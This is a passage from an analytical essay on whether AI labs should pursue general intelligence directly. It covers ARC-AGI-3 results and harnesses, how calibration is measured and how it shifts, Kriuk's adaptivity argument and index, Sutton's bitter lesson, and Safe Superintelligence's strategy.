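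Astra was much less cost-efficient than the human testers. The run in which it scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid the testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### How much of the rise came from general progress

Work aimed at the benchmark can raise scores without making a system more general. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with one that researchers at Duke University had built using a few public games. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that used no trained model. It kept a map of every state it had reached and systematically explored the untried actions. The program solved a median of 30 of the preview's 52 levels, far more than the language models of the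 time, but it wouldn't help with other kinds of work, such as coding an expense claim.

The most striking harness results come from the 25 public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and plan with it. They report about 99% without changing any weights, but ARC Prize hasn't verified the score. When a game goes badly, they also rerun it with a stronger model and keep the better result. NVIDIA completed all 183 public levels with Opus 5 inside an agent system that it had first used to speed up code for its processors. This reuse suggests that the method is more general than a harness built for games, although NVIDIA's interface for the games borrowed from an earlier ARC system. NVIDIA warns that the difference between its 100% and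 ARC Prize's figure of about 30% shouldn't be treated as a measure of its system's contribution.

ARC Prize doesn't accept public-set scores as evidence of progress. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a large improvement in Sol's results to two general-purpose settings, retained reasoning and condensed histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score as 38.3%. This appears to be a score on the public games, since Zeng and colleagues put Sol's earlier public score at 13.33%, about a third of that. It therefore can't be compared with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private games. Chollet accepts such settings if the developer didn't create them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer can use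 them. That seems the right standard, because an accountancy firm would benefit from these settings but gain nothing from Duke's harness.

The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is harder to attribute, because the harness stayed the same and the model changed. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which limits the value of narrow preparation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize also credits better reasoning for Opus 5's earlier jump. But the format had been public since a preview in July 2025, and a developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games without anyone outside knowing, which the Standard harness does not control for.

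Astra's results on other tests suggest that its gain was narrower than its ARC-AGI-3 score alone implies. TNW reports that Astra at first scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and that the model it replaced had the same score. Astra improved at long knowledge-work tasks but did worse on some others, including long-context reasoning. Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tasks the next day, so the old version may have missed some of the improvement.

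General progress still seems to explain most of the improvement across the whole series. *ARC-AGI-3* attributes the breakthrough to models that reason before they answer. It reports that language models without step-by-step reasoning still did poorly on the first ARC puzzles in March 2026, so making the same kind of model bigger was not enough. A laboratory pursuing AGI directly could have chosen the reasoning method because it helps with mathematics and programming, and improved its ARC results as a by-product.

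The games also leave out much of what makes real shifts difficult. ARC Prize notes that they are deterministic and have fixed goals. Samothrakis and colleagues want a test of concept drift, the same problem as in the contractor's lunch example, where the rules change without warning. For instance, a rook might start to move like a bishop in the middle of a chess game.

### How to measure calibration

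Expected calibration error (ECE) sums up a model's calibration in one number. Researchers group its answers by stated confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

Suppose the model codes 200 bills. It gives 90% confidence on 100 of them and gets 70 right. It gives 60% confidence on the other 100 and gets 60 right.

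ECE = (0.5 × |0.90 − 0.70|) + (0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60|) = 0.10

The model is overconfident on the first group and perfectly calibrated on the second.

Now suppose the model gave 65% confidence on every bill. Its ECE would be zero, because it got 130 of the 200 bills (65%) right, but the accountants couldn't tell which bills to check first. The overconfident model puts the bills in a useful order, since its 90% group contains fewer mistakes. The best solution is to relabel that group as 70%, which keeps the order and reduces the ECE to zero.

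The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The overconfident model scores 0.245, the one that always says 65% scores about 0.228, and the relabelled one scores 0.225. The last two scores are close because the relabelled model's confidence levels, 70% and 60%, are both near 65%. If the model could separate the bills into a group it got 95% right and a group it got 35% right, and reported those figures as its confidence, its score would fall to about 0.138.

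### What pretraining and later tuning do to confidence

Pretraining encourages good calibration because a model's average loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a certain phrase is followed by the same word 70% of the time. A model that gives that word 90% and the alternative 10% has an average loss of 0.76, while a model that gives them 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.61.

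Reinforcement learning doesn't reward calibrated probabilities if the grader awards one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Suppose the model thinks that code A has a 70% chance of being right and code B a 30% chance. If it chose between them in those proportions, it would be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. If it always chose A, it would be right 70% of the time. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A towards 100%, so that probability no longer reflects how likely A is to be right.

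In OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, the pretrained model's expected calibration error (ECE) on a set of multiple-choice questions was 0.007. After reinforcement learning it was 0.074, about ten times as large. OpenAI measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters. The tuned model may still have contained some information about how likely its answers were to be correct. In 2023 Tian and colleagues found that the confidence tuned models stated in words was often better calibrated than their internal probabilities.

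### Whether scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that tests as well as training encourage overconfident answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know", so it should always guess if it is trying to maximise its score.

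OpenAI's post about the paper compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many mistakes.

The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − (0.4 × 3) = −0.6 points, so it should say "I don't know".

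This would remove the reward for wild guesses, but only a calibrated model could follow the instruction well. In the earlier example, the model would answer all the bills on which it claimed 90% confidence. Since it was right on only 70% of them, it would average 0.7 − (0.3 × 3) = −0.2 per bill. Training the model on such scores would push it to correct its confidence, which is probably the proposal's main value.

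Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also explain why even well-calibrated pretrained models make some errors. A person's date of birth follows no pattern, so a model can only memorise it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, the researchers expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Better tuning could teach the model to decline those questions, but wouldn't supply the missing dates.

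The 2026 figures suggest that developers are making some progress. TNW reports that the hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test fell from 92% for the previous model to 51% for Astra. This rate is the share of questions a model doesn't get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer, so Astra declined far more often when it didn't know. On the same measure, o4-mini's SimpleQA results would give 99% and GPT-5-thinking-mini's 33%.

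Astra had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on OpenAI's own test. OpenAI briefly changed the figure to 2% in its launch post, then changed it back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI hadn't even disclosed how many questions the test contained. None of these numbers measures calibration error, because the tests don't compare stated confidence with accuracy.

### Does scale remove miscalibration?

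Kriuk says that current systems are systematically miscalibrated and that scale doesn't reliably fix this. He gives no measurements, but other researchers have measured calibration, and they disagree about whether scale improves or worsens it.

Guo et al. (2017) found that large modern image networks were more overconfident than smaller, older ones. Minderer et al. (2021) found that some of the newest and largest image networks were among the best calibrated. For language models, Kadavath et al. (2022) at Anthropic reported that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with size. On SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, OpenAI's larger models were better calibrated than its smaller ones, though all of them were overconfident.

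Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions published in 2025, produced much worse figures. GPT-4o answered about 3% correctly, with a calibration error of around 90%. But the organisers had kept only questions that leading models failed, which can make even a calibrated model look overconfident. For example, the firm's model was right on 60 of the 100 bills to which it gave 60% confidence, but someone who kept only the 40 mistakes would conclude that it was 60% confident and always wrong.

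Kriuk claimed only that scale isn't a reliable cure, so the claim still holds. However, the GPT-4 result suggests that much of the problem comes from tuning after pretraining, and researchers can often correct it with few resources. Guo and colleagues corrected most of the overconfidence in their image networks with temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by one constant before converting them into probabilities. In 2025 Damani and colleagues added a Brier-score term to the reward in reinforcement learning. Their models were much better calibrated than models trained with ordinary rewards, and no less accurate. Specialised work has therefore done better on calibration than it did on image shifts in 2020, at least when new questions resemble those that researchers used to make the correction.

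### Calibration when the data change

Calibration describes how a model performs on a particular mix of inputs, so each kind of shift can make it worse. Suppose the firm's model gives 80% confidence on every bill and is right on 85% of the printed ones and 60% of the handwritten ones. If 80% of the bills are printed, it is right on (0.8 × 85%) + (0.2 × 60%) = 80% and looks perfectly calibrated. If handwritten bills rise to 80% of the total, it is right on only 65%, even though its accuracy on each kind is unchanged.

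Label shift can make a model underconfident. Suppose that 80% of client-entertainment bills are for two people, but only 20% of staff meals are. When 10% of all bills are client entertainment, a bill for two has a 31% chance of being one:

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

When the sales company raises the share to 50%, the chance becomes 80%:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

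A model that still says 31% is badly wrong, but the firm can correct it without any retraining if it knows the new share.

Experiments show the same weakness in real networks. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues tested image classifiers and other models on increasingly altered data, and calibration generally got worse along with accuracy. Temperature scaling fitted to the original data improved calibration on similar data, but helped much less as the data changed more. Combining the predictions of several separately trained networks held up best. Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

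Concept drift is the hardest case for the accountants. After the tax authority changes its rule, the model may still code lunches with contractors as staff meals, with 95% confidence, because the bills themselves haven't changed. If the firm checks only low-confidence claims, it will miss this mistake, so it has to check a random sample of high-confidence claims too.

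## The argument that direct pursuit is premature

When the accountants' model fails, a person has to explain the expense codes again, notice that a tax rule has changed, or check the claims the model made too confidently. Boris Kriuk thinks that researchers should first work on reducing this dependence on people, and that pursuing AGI directly is premature until they have done so.

His *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (May 2026) is an independent, single-author monograph. It reports no new experiments, and he helped to build nearly all the systems in its case studies. It seems to have received no published reply. The Brief's *The missing AI stage between narrow and general intelligence* (2026) summarises it without criticism.

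### The steps of the argument

Kriuk starts from his list of seven open problems, which includes continual learning and out-of-distribution generalisation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any plausible AGI would need solutions to these problems, and most of them are failures to adapt without human help.
2. Adaptivity has near-term targets that researchers can measure, while AGI has no agreed definition to measure against.
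3. A laboratory that pursues AGI directly must either solve the problems as by-products or build a system that doesn't need them solved. Solving them as by-products is adaptivity research under another name, and it goes faster when researchers name it. Doing without solutions means relying on scale, which can't close the gap.
4. Aiming at AGI directly therefore gains a laboratory nothing, and it should work on adaptivity first.

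Kriuk calls the stage he wants researchers to aim for Artificial Adaptive Intelligence (AAI). A system has AAI to the extent that it performs about as well as hand-tuned systems on a range of tasks without anyone setting its hyperparameters for each task. A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose, such as the step size in the training rule. Kriuk uses the word very broadly, to include the number of layers in a network, the template for a prompt and any default value that came with the software. He accepts that no existing system works without them.

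### Whether "adaptation" describes one problem

Kriuk restates five of his seven problems in terms of adaptation. Poor out-of-distribution generalisation is a failure to adapt to new data, and catastrophic forgetting is a failure to adapt to a new task without discarding old ones. Miscalibration is a failure to adapt confidence to competence. A system that takes an instruction too literally has failed to adapt its interpretation to the context. The fifth problem, autonomous adaptation, is adaptation by name, so only four of the seven problems count as evidence for the claim. He treats the other two, compositional reasoning and learning from limited data, as exceptions, saying that adaptivity either makes them possible or is closely entangled with them.

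Almost any failure would fit this wording. For example, a model that gets a sum wrong has failed to adapt its answer to the numbers. If the four problems were one, a remedy for one should help with the others, but the known remedies are mostly separate. Mixing old examples into new training reduces forgetting, but there is no particular reason to expect it to correct overconfidence. Temperature scaling corrects much of a model's overconfidence but can't restore a lost skill.

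Forgetting fits the description worst. The network with two weights adapted perfectly to its new task without anyone adjusting it, and that ruined its answer on the old task. Kriuk handles this by defining adaptivity to include preserving old skills. It is reasonable to want a system to do that, but the definition makes continual learning an adaptivity problem automatically.

The word also changes meaning between the list and the definition. In the list, a system adapts if its behaviour suits new circumstances, but in the definition it adapts if it chooses its own settings. MorphBoost, one of Kriuk's systems, makes predictions with a series of decision trees and automatically determines how each tree should grow. A firm that used it to code expenses would have fewer settings to choose, but might still get confident wrong answers on handwritten bills. Conversely, an engineer who picks a temperature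 constant by hand improves a model's calibration but adds a setting for people to choose.

Glenn's essay *AAI*, on the website of the AI company Imbue, uses the same abbreviation and also argues that AI lacks adaptation, not generality. Glenn compares present AI to an agency that sends a different polymath every morning, none of whom shares notes with the others, and wants systems that absorb new guidance at the same level as what they learned in training. Such a system would remember the firm's expense codes, while one that scored well on Kriuk's definition by choosing its own step size could still forget them.

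His grouping does draw attention to the human labour of maintaining a model. He describes a typical model in commercial use whose accuracy drifts until an alert goes off. An engineer finds that the data have changed, adjusts how they are prepared, retrains the model and puts it back into service. None of this labour appears in any published score, and a laboratory comparing two models should want to know how much of it each one needs. But some human help is information, such as telling the model about the new tax rule on lunches with contractors. Kriuk counts choosing a prompt template as setting a hyperparameter, and it isn't clear whether he would also count adding a sentence about the new rule to the prompt.

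### The adaptivity index

To measure adaptivity, Kriuk proposes an adaptivity index:

index = (1 ÷ number of decisions) × sum over decisions of (weight × degree to which the system makes the decision)

The decisions are all the choices that affect how a system behaves on a task. The degree is 0 for a decision settled by a person or a default, and 1 for a decision the system works out from the task. Each decision is weighted by how much it matters, and the weights sum to the number of decisions.

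Suppose that using a model for expense coding involves ten equally important decisions. People make six, including the training step size and the wording of the instructions. The system makes the other four, such as what to look up before it codes a claim.

4 ÷ 10 = 0.40

Somebody now divides the look-up decision into five smaller ones: which client's records to search, which months, which suppliers, which price range and how many claims to read. The system makes all five, as it did before. There are now 14 decisions, and the system makes eight of them.

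8 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.57

The index has risen by almost half, though the system has not changed. If someone had divided one of the human decisions into five instead, the index would have fallen to 4 ÷ 14, or about 0.29.

Kriuk anticipates some of this. He writes that the same system can have different indices under different sets of decisions, so honest reports must specify the set, and that the direction of change matters more than the absolute value. Weighting can also return the index in the example to 0.40, if the five finer decisions share the weight of the original one. But somebody has to choose the weights, and he concedes that there is no principled way to eliminate that judgment. He recommends trying several sets of weights to see whether the comparison between systems still holds, which would at least expose the worst cases.

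The index can rise even when a change isn't progress by Kriuk's own rule. Suppose a developer replaces the hand-set step size with a controller that sets it automatically but has one constant that the developer must choose. People still make six decisions and the system now makes five, so the index rises from 0.40 to 5 ÷ 11, or about 0.45. Elsewhere in the book, Kriuk says that such a change is progress only if it reduces the total number of values that the system doesn't work out for itself, and that total is still six.

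This version of the index also leaves out how well the system works. He would check that separately, but an earlier version in the book includes it:

index = (1 − human decisions needed ÷ human decisions a hand-tuned specialist needs) × (performance ÷ the specialist's performance)

If the specialist needs ten decisions, a system that needs six and performs 95% as well scores 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. A system that needs none and performs half as well as the specialist scores 0.50, so the formula ranks it higher, even though an accountant would not choose it. Kriuk could exclude this second system because his definition requires competitive performance.

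The book contains more useful measures than the index. One tests how often a system detects a real change in its circumstances, how quickly it responds and how often it raises a false alarm. The firm could run a version of this by changing the rule on contractors' lunches partway through a batch of claims and counting how many corrections the model needs before it codes the lunches the new way.

Another measure plots performance on a new kind of task against the number of examples and human decisions the system needed. Kriuk prefers a system that needs many examples and no decisions to one that needs few examples and many decisions. The accountants might prefer the second system, because they have to supply the examples. Correcting 500 claims at two minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, while correcting 20 claims and choosing six settings, at an hour per setting, takes less than seven.

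He admits that the field still lacks a standard benchmark for adaptivity, so his contrast with AGI is weaker than it looks. Researchers can also calculate Hendrycks and colleagues' ten-ability AGI score today, and that score also depends on disputed weights.

### What a direct programme could gain

Kriuk gives no evidence that researchers solve these problems faster when they name them. General work can be cheaper, because one project can improve many capabilities. In-context learning, for example, was a by-product of general work. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and improves ten capabilities that a laboratory values equally. Each improvement then costs $10 million, so the laboratory would need a good reason to spend $20 million on just one. It might do so because it can't choose which ten capabilities a general run will improve, and the one its customers need most may not be among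 them.

A name can also lead researchers to the wrong mechanism. MAML, a 2017 method for learning new tasks from a few examples, trains a network's starting weights so that a few further updates are enough for each new task. Someone who took this to be the problem itself would have spent the next few years looking for better updates. GPT-3 then learned from examples in its prompt without updating its weights. The name "meta-learning" didn't mislead everyone, since some researchers in that field were already building networks that read examples as input. But a laboratory that took "adaptivity" to mean having fewer hyperparameters could spend a year automating its step sizes without changing its model's memory.

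Some evidence does favour purpose-built methods for choosing hyperparameters, the task at the centre of Kriuk's book. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared language-model agents with older, purpose-built search algorithms at tuning a small language model on the same computing budget. The older algorithms consistently did better when the methods had to choose from a fixed range of settings. Letting an agent rewrite the training code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The agents struggled to keep track of the search from one trial to the next, while the older algorithms lacked the agents' knowledge of the subject.

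The best method in the study, called Centaur, was a hybrid of the two. With a language model of only 0.8 billion weights, it beat every method of either kind working alone. This weighs against relying only on general progress, though the agents used models from early 2026, and newer ones may keep better track of their own work. The result doesn't quite support AAI either, because Kriuk doesn't count automated tuning as adaptivity when people have designed the search.

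His third step also leaves out the option of pursuing AGI directly and naming adaptivity as part of it. Voss (2002) did this in *Essentials of general intelligence*, an essay subtitled "the direct path to AGI". The essay says AGI requires a highly adaptive system that can acquire an extremely wide range of knowledge and skills by itself, and improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning. For Voss, adaptivity was a design requirement for a general system, so researchers did not need to treat it as a separate stage.

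Aiming at AGI could also keep a laboratory's attention on capabilities that adaptivity doesn't cover. Kriuk names abstraction (working at levels of description that nobody specified in advance), grounding (connecting what a system represents to a model of the world that it can test and revise) and agency (forming and revising its own goals). He says AAI addresses none of these directly, and that adaptivity is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. A laboratory that chose its projects by the adaptivity index would have no reason to work on any of them, so it is hard to see how he can also claim that aiming at AGI adds nothing.

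His case against relying on scale is uneven. He accepts that larger models cover far more tasks, but objects that they can't change their own structure. In his example, a transformer (the usual design for a language model) with 70 billion weights doesn't become a decision tree when a decision tree would work better. That is true of the network, but a model that can write and run programs can build a decision tree and use it.

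He also says that a leading model in 2026 needs orders of magnitude more people to build and run than a narrow model did in 2016. He gives no figures, and his index counts human decisions per task, not in total. If 5,000 people support a model that does 100,000 different jobs, that is one person for every 20 jobs, while a narrow system with a team of five needs five people for one job.

### Whether in-context learning already counts

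In-context learning complicates Kriuk's argument because it looks very much like adaptation but is a by-product of general training. The accountants' model, for example, picks up their codes from a few pasted claims without any change to its settings.

His definition of AAI has three conditions. The system must perform competitively with one that people tuned for the task. The settings people choose must not depend on the task. The system must also reconfigure itself based on what it infers about the task, and he explicitly accepts in-context learning as a way to do this. The accountants' model could therefore qualify to a fair degree if it codes claims well and the firm uses the same setup for every client.

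He is less generous to large pretrained models as a class. He gives them credit for in-context learning only to the extent that the model does the adapting, rather than the person writing its prompts. He finds them weak on his other criteria because they have no standard way to detect that their circumstances have changed, people choose a very large number of their settings, and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) often damages older skills. He concludes that they are an especially capable kind of narrow system.

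Unlike fine-tuning, in-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't overwrite an old skill. If the model picks up a wrong pattern from the pasted claims, the firm can start a new session. The main weakness of in-context learning is that the new session also loses the correct patterns.

The point about settings conflicts with his own definition. The definition allows settings that stay the same for every task, but the criterion counts all settings, including the mix of text in the training data. An assistant can therefore meet the definition and fail the criterion. His complaint about detecting change is more convincing. A model might detect that its first handwritten bill is different and warn the accountants, but ordinary training does little to encourage this.

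The verdict also depends on what counts as part of the system. Kriuk attributes much of the adaptation to the software and staff around the model. If the firm's assistant includes a program that monitors incoming bills and looks up old claims, the assistant may detect changes that the model alone would miss. The same problem arises with ARC-AGI-3, so the AGI Society had to report two scores for Astra.

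### An argument from feedback

These objections don't refute a more modest argument, which is that measurable problems give researchers feedback they can't get from a goal whose meaning they dispute. This argument doesn't depend on the index or on the claim that the open problems are all one problem.

Suppose the laboratory has two designs for learning after release. It teaches each one the expense codes of ten clients, gives it other work for two weeks and then tests it. The first design retains 70% of the codes and loses 2 points of accuracy on its old tasks. The second retains 85% and loses 15 points. The researchers now know that the first needs to retain more of what it learns and the second needs to lose less of its earlier ability, and they can test a revised version of each in another two weeks. If they had asked which design was closer to AGI, people with different definitions of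 AGI could still have disagreed after seeing the results.

Goldfeder and colleagues similarly claim that being able to measure progress precisely is one of the strongest catalysts of progress. They say an enormous body of evidence supports this but cite only one paper, whose lead author is one of them. The claim is still plausible. Their measure, speed of adaptation, also does not require counting decisions.

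The argument from feedback applies equally to adaptivity, calibration, compositional reasoning and anything else with a good test. It therefore fits the recommendation of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that the field pursue several specific goals better than it fits Kriuk's view of adaptivity as "the road itself".

It also does not show that direct pursuit is premature. A laboratory that trains larger models gets plenty of feedback from the training loss and from benchmarks run on every new version. Those figures are poor evidence of whether a model will remember an expense code next month, so the laboratory should run the two-week memory test whichever approach it takes. Whether it should also pay a team to raise the test score depends on how likely the next general model is to raise it anyway.

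## The argument for pursuing general capability directly

The history of AI gives a laboratory some reason to expect that its next general model will do better on the memory test without a dedicated team. In several fields, researchers spent years analysing a problem, and then a simpler method that used more computation outperformed theirs. The best-known argument for direct pursuit is based on this record. Supporters of direct pursuit also argue that a company does better research if it sells nothing until it reaches its goal, and that sufficiently capable AI would solve whatever problems remain.

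### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research is that general methods that exploit growing computation eventually prove most effective, by a large margin. Researchers often build their own knowledge of a problem into a system. This helps at first, but later the system stops improving, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computation for search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

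Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper while researchers plan as if the supply were fixed. Suppose a team's knowledge of accountancy makes its program as good as a general program with ten times the computing power. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, the general program catches up in under seven years:

2 years × log₂(10) ≈ 6.6 years

This assumes that the team's program can't use the extra computation itself. Sutton accepts that the two approaches needn't conflict, but he says they do in practice, because time spent on one is taken from the other. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

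He gives four examples. Deep Blue won at chess through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical methods beat entries built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers discarded hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes once neural networks could learn their own.

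Sutton picked these cases because they fit his argument, and he doesn't count the ones that don't. AlphaFold, for instance, owed much of its success to design choices specific to proteins. Sutton also mentions that modern vision networks still use convolution, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. So researchers still build some human knowledge into these systems, although much less than they once expected.

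A bigger limitation is that chess, Go, speech and vision were narrow problems with their own measures of success. The essay is about how to solve a problem, so it doesn't settle whether to work on general capability directly or on intermediate targets. A laboratory could fully accept the essay and still spend the year on an intermediate target such as learning after release, provided it used a method that improves with more computation. To support direct pursuit, the history would have to include examples of general work solving problems that nobody was aiming at.

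### A language problem that general models absorbed

Working out what a pronoun refers to is an example. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", the word "it" means the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't show which one is meant, so Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed pairs of sentences like these, called Winograd schemas, as a test of common sense. Guessing gets half of them right.

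In 2018 Emami and colleagues built a system specifically for Winograd schemas. It analysed the structure of each sentence, turned the sentence into web searches and looked for text describing a similar situation. It got 57% of the standard set of 273 schemas right. A year later OpenAI's GPT-2, which had learned only to predict text, got 71%. GPT-3 reached 88% in 2020 without any worked examples.

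OpenAI found that 132 of the schemas had been in GPT-3's training text in some form, but removing the suspect examples lowered the score by less than 3 points. The set was also easier than it looked. On WinoGrande, a larger collection filtered to remove accidental clues, GPT-3 scored 78% with worked examples, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023. Scores on both tests rose through general progress rather than training aimed at pronouns, so the solution was a real by-product.

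It is less clear that general training will also produce long-term memory. Predicting the next word of many ordinary sentences requires working out what "it" refers to, so training on text rewards that skill directly. The same training doesn't reward remembering an accountant's expense codes a month after release, when the weights no longer change. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores fit this explanation, since GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4 overall but both got zero for long-term storage. A laboratory deciding whether to wait for a missing capability to emerge as a by-product should therefore ask whether its general training rewards that capability.

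### What Sutton thinks language models lack

Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, does not see it as a reason to build larger language models, though people often cite it as one. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he says that language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. He was a little more cautious in a lecture at MIT in May 2026, saying that "we just have to see" whether that happens, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture* (2026).

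He objects that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what will happen if it acts. It has no goal in the outside world, so it gets no feedback during normal use on whether it did the right thing. He also says it can't be surprised in any meaningful sense, because an unexpected event doesn't change it.

Patel replies that models do notice mistakes within a session and change their approach, and that reinforcement learning can give them goals. A model had by then won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answers that mathematics is closer to computation, whereas the consequences of acting in the world have to be learned. That answer seems hasty, because a model that practises programming already learns from the consequences of running its code. But Sutton's objection still holds in one respect, since this learning normally stops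 when the model is released.

Patel also asks why researchers can't start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton says nothing rules this out, but in practice people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge. The history of Go supports him up to a point. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then from playing itself, and it beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The next year AlphaGo Zero, which had seen no human games, beat that version 100 games to nil. But starting with human games hadn't prevented AlphaGo from beating the best human players, or DeepMind from training without human games a year later. The Go results are also consistent with Patel's argument, in a later essay, that imitation and learning from experience aren't mutually exclusive.

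Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from an Alberta research institute, gives Sutton's own list of what is missing: agents that learn continually, models of the world and planning, high-level knowledge that an agent can learn, and learning how to generalise. His proposed design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), is meant to supply all of these. An OaK agent would in effect choose its own intermediate targets. It picks out a feature of its experience, such as the sound a toy makes, and sets itself the subproblem of making it happen again. Solving the subproblem gives it an option, a way of behaving that brings the feature about. The agent then learns what usually follows when it uses that option, and builds further features on top.

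OaK doesn't yet exist at any large scale. Sutton told his MIT audience that it needs reliable continual learning and that "we don't have it yet", The Tech reports. He called this the principal reason he couldn't show large examples. Sutton's essay is the main argument for general methods, but his work on OaK still depends on solving a specific problem.

### The straight shot

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Its founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, describes the company as "the world's first straight-shot SSI lab, with one goal and one product". The company says that selling nothing along the way spares its staff the distraction of management and product cycles, and that its business model protects both safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure.

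The first reason is plausible. A laboratory that sells a model to accountants needs people to handle complaints, keep the service running and make the next version better at spreadsheets. But customers also pay for research and reveal what the model can't do, which an organisation without users has to find out for itself.

Anthropic has also raised far more money than SSI. SSI has raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total at $141 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which is more than twice SSI's total funding. If AGI depends mainly on scale, the straight shot looks like a poor plan.

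Sutskever describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects the following years to be an age of research, in which progress depends on new ideas. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform what models can do. Marketing AI Institute summarises the new focus as reliable generalisation and sample efficiency. A company that needs ideas more than processors can manage with less money, at least until it has something worth scaling.

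He has also qualified the plan. In November 2025 he told Patel that staying out of day-to-day competition had a lot of merit, but that SSI might change course if the work took a long time, or because there is value in people seeing powerful AI in use. He expected a gradual release in any case. He compared the system to a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but is keen to learn, and who would pick up a profession by doing it. He was no longer describing a finished system that could already do every job. Because the product would keep learning after release, the first version would need customers to learn from.

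By its second anniversary, SSI had no product and had given no public demonstration, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). In July 2026 Nvidia announced an investment that should increase SSI's computing capacity about tenfold. Exame reports that Nvidia agreed only after rare access to SSI's secret research, and that Sutskever said he had research worth scaling. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера* quotes him as saying that the work concerns overlooked aspects of how the human brain works. Nvidia's investment is mildly encouraging, but Nvidia also has a commercial interest in SSI because it sells the processors SSI will use.

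In late August, Globes reported that an investor had said SSI's first language model was only days away. It also reported speculation from people outside the company that the model's weights change as it reads, so that it keeps what it learns. SSI doesn't appear to have released such a model since. The same article describes investors pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product, so a company with no customers to satisfy can still face commercial pressure from its investors.

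SSI is weak evidence for direct pursuit. Nobody outside the organisation can judge its results, and although its business plan is unusually direct, what is known of its research sounds like work on intermediate targets.

### Whether AGI would solve the remaining problems

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Some supporters of direct pursuit conclude from this that a laboratory shouldn't spend years on a hard problem that AGI could solve quickly.

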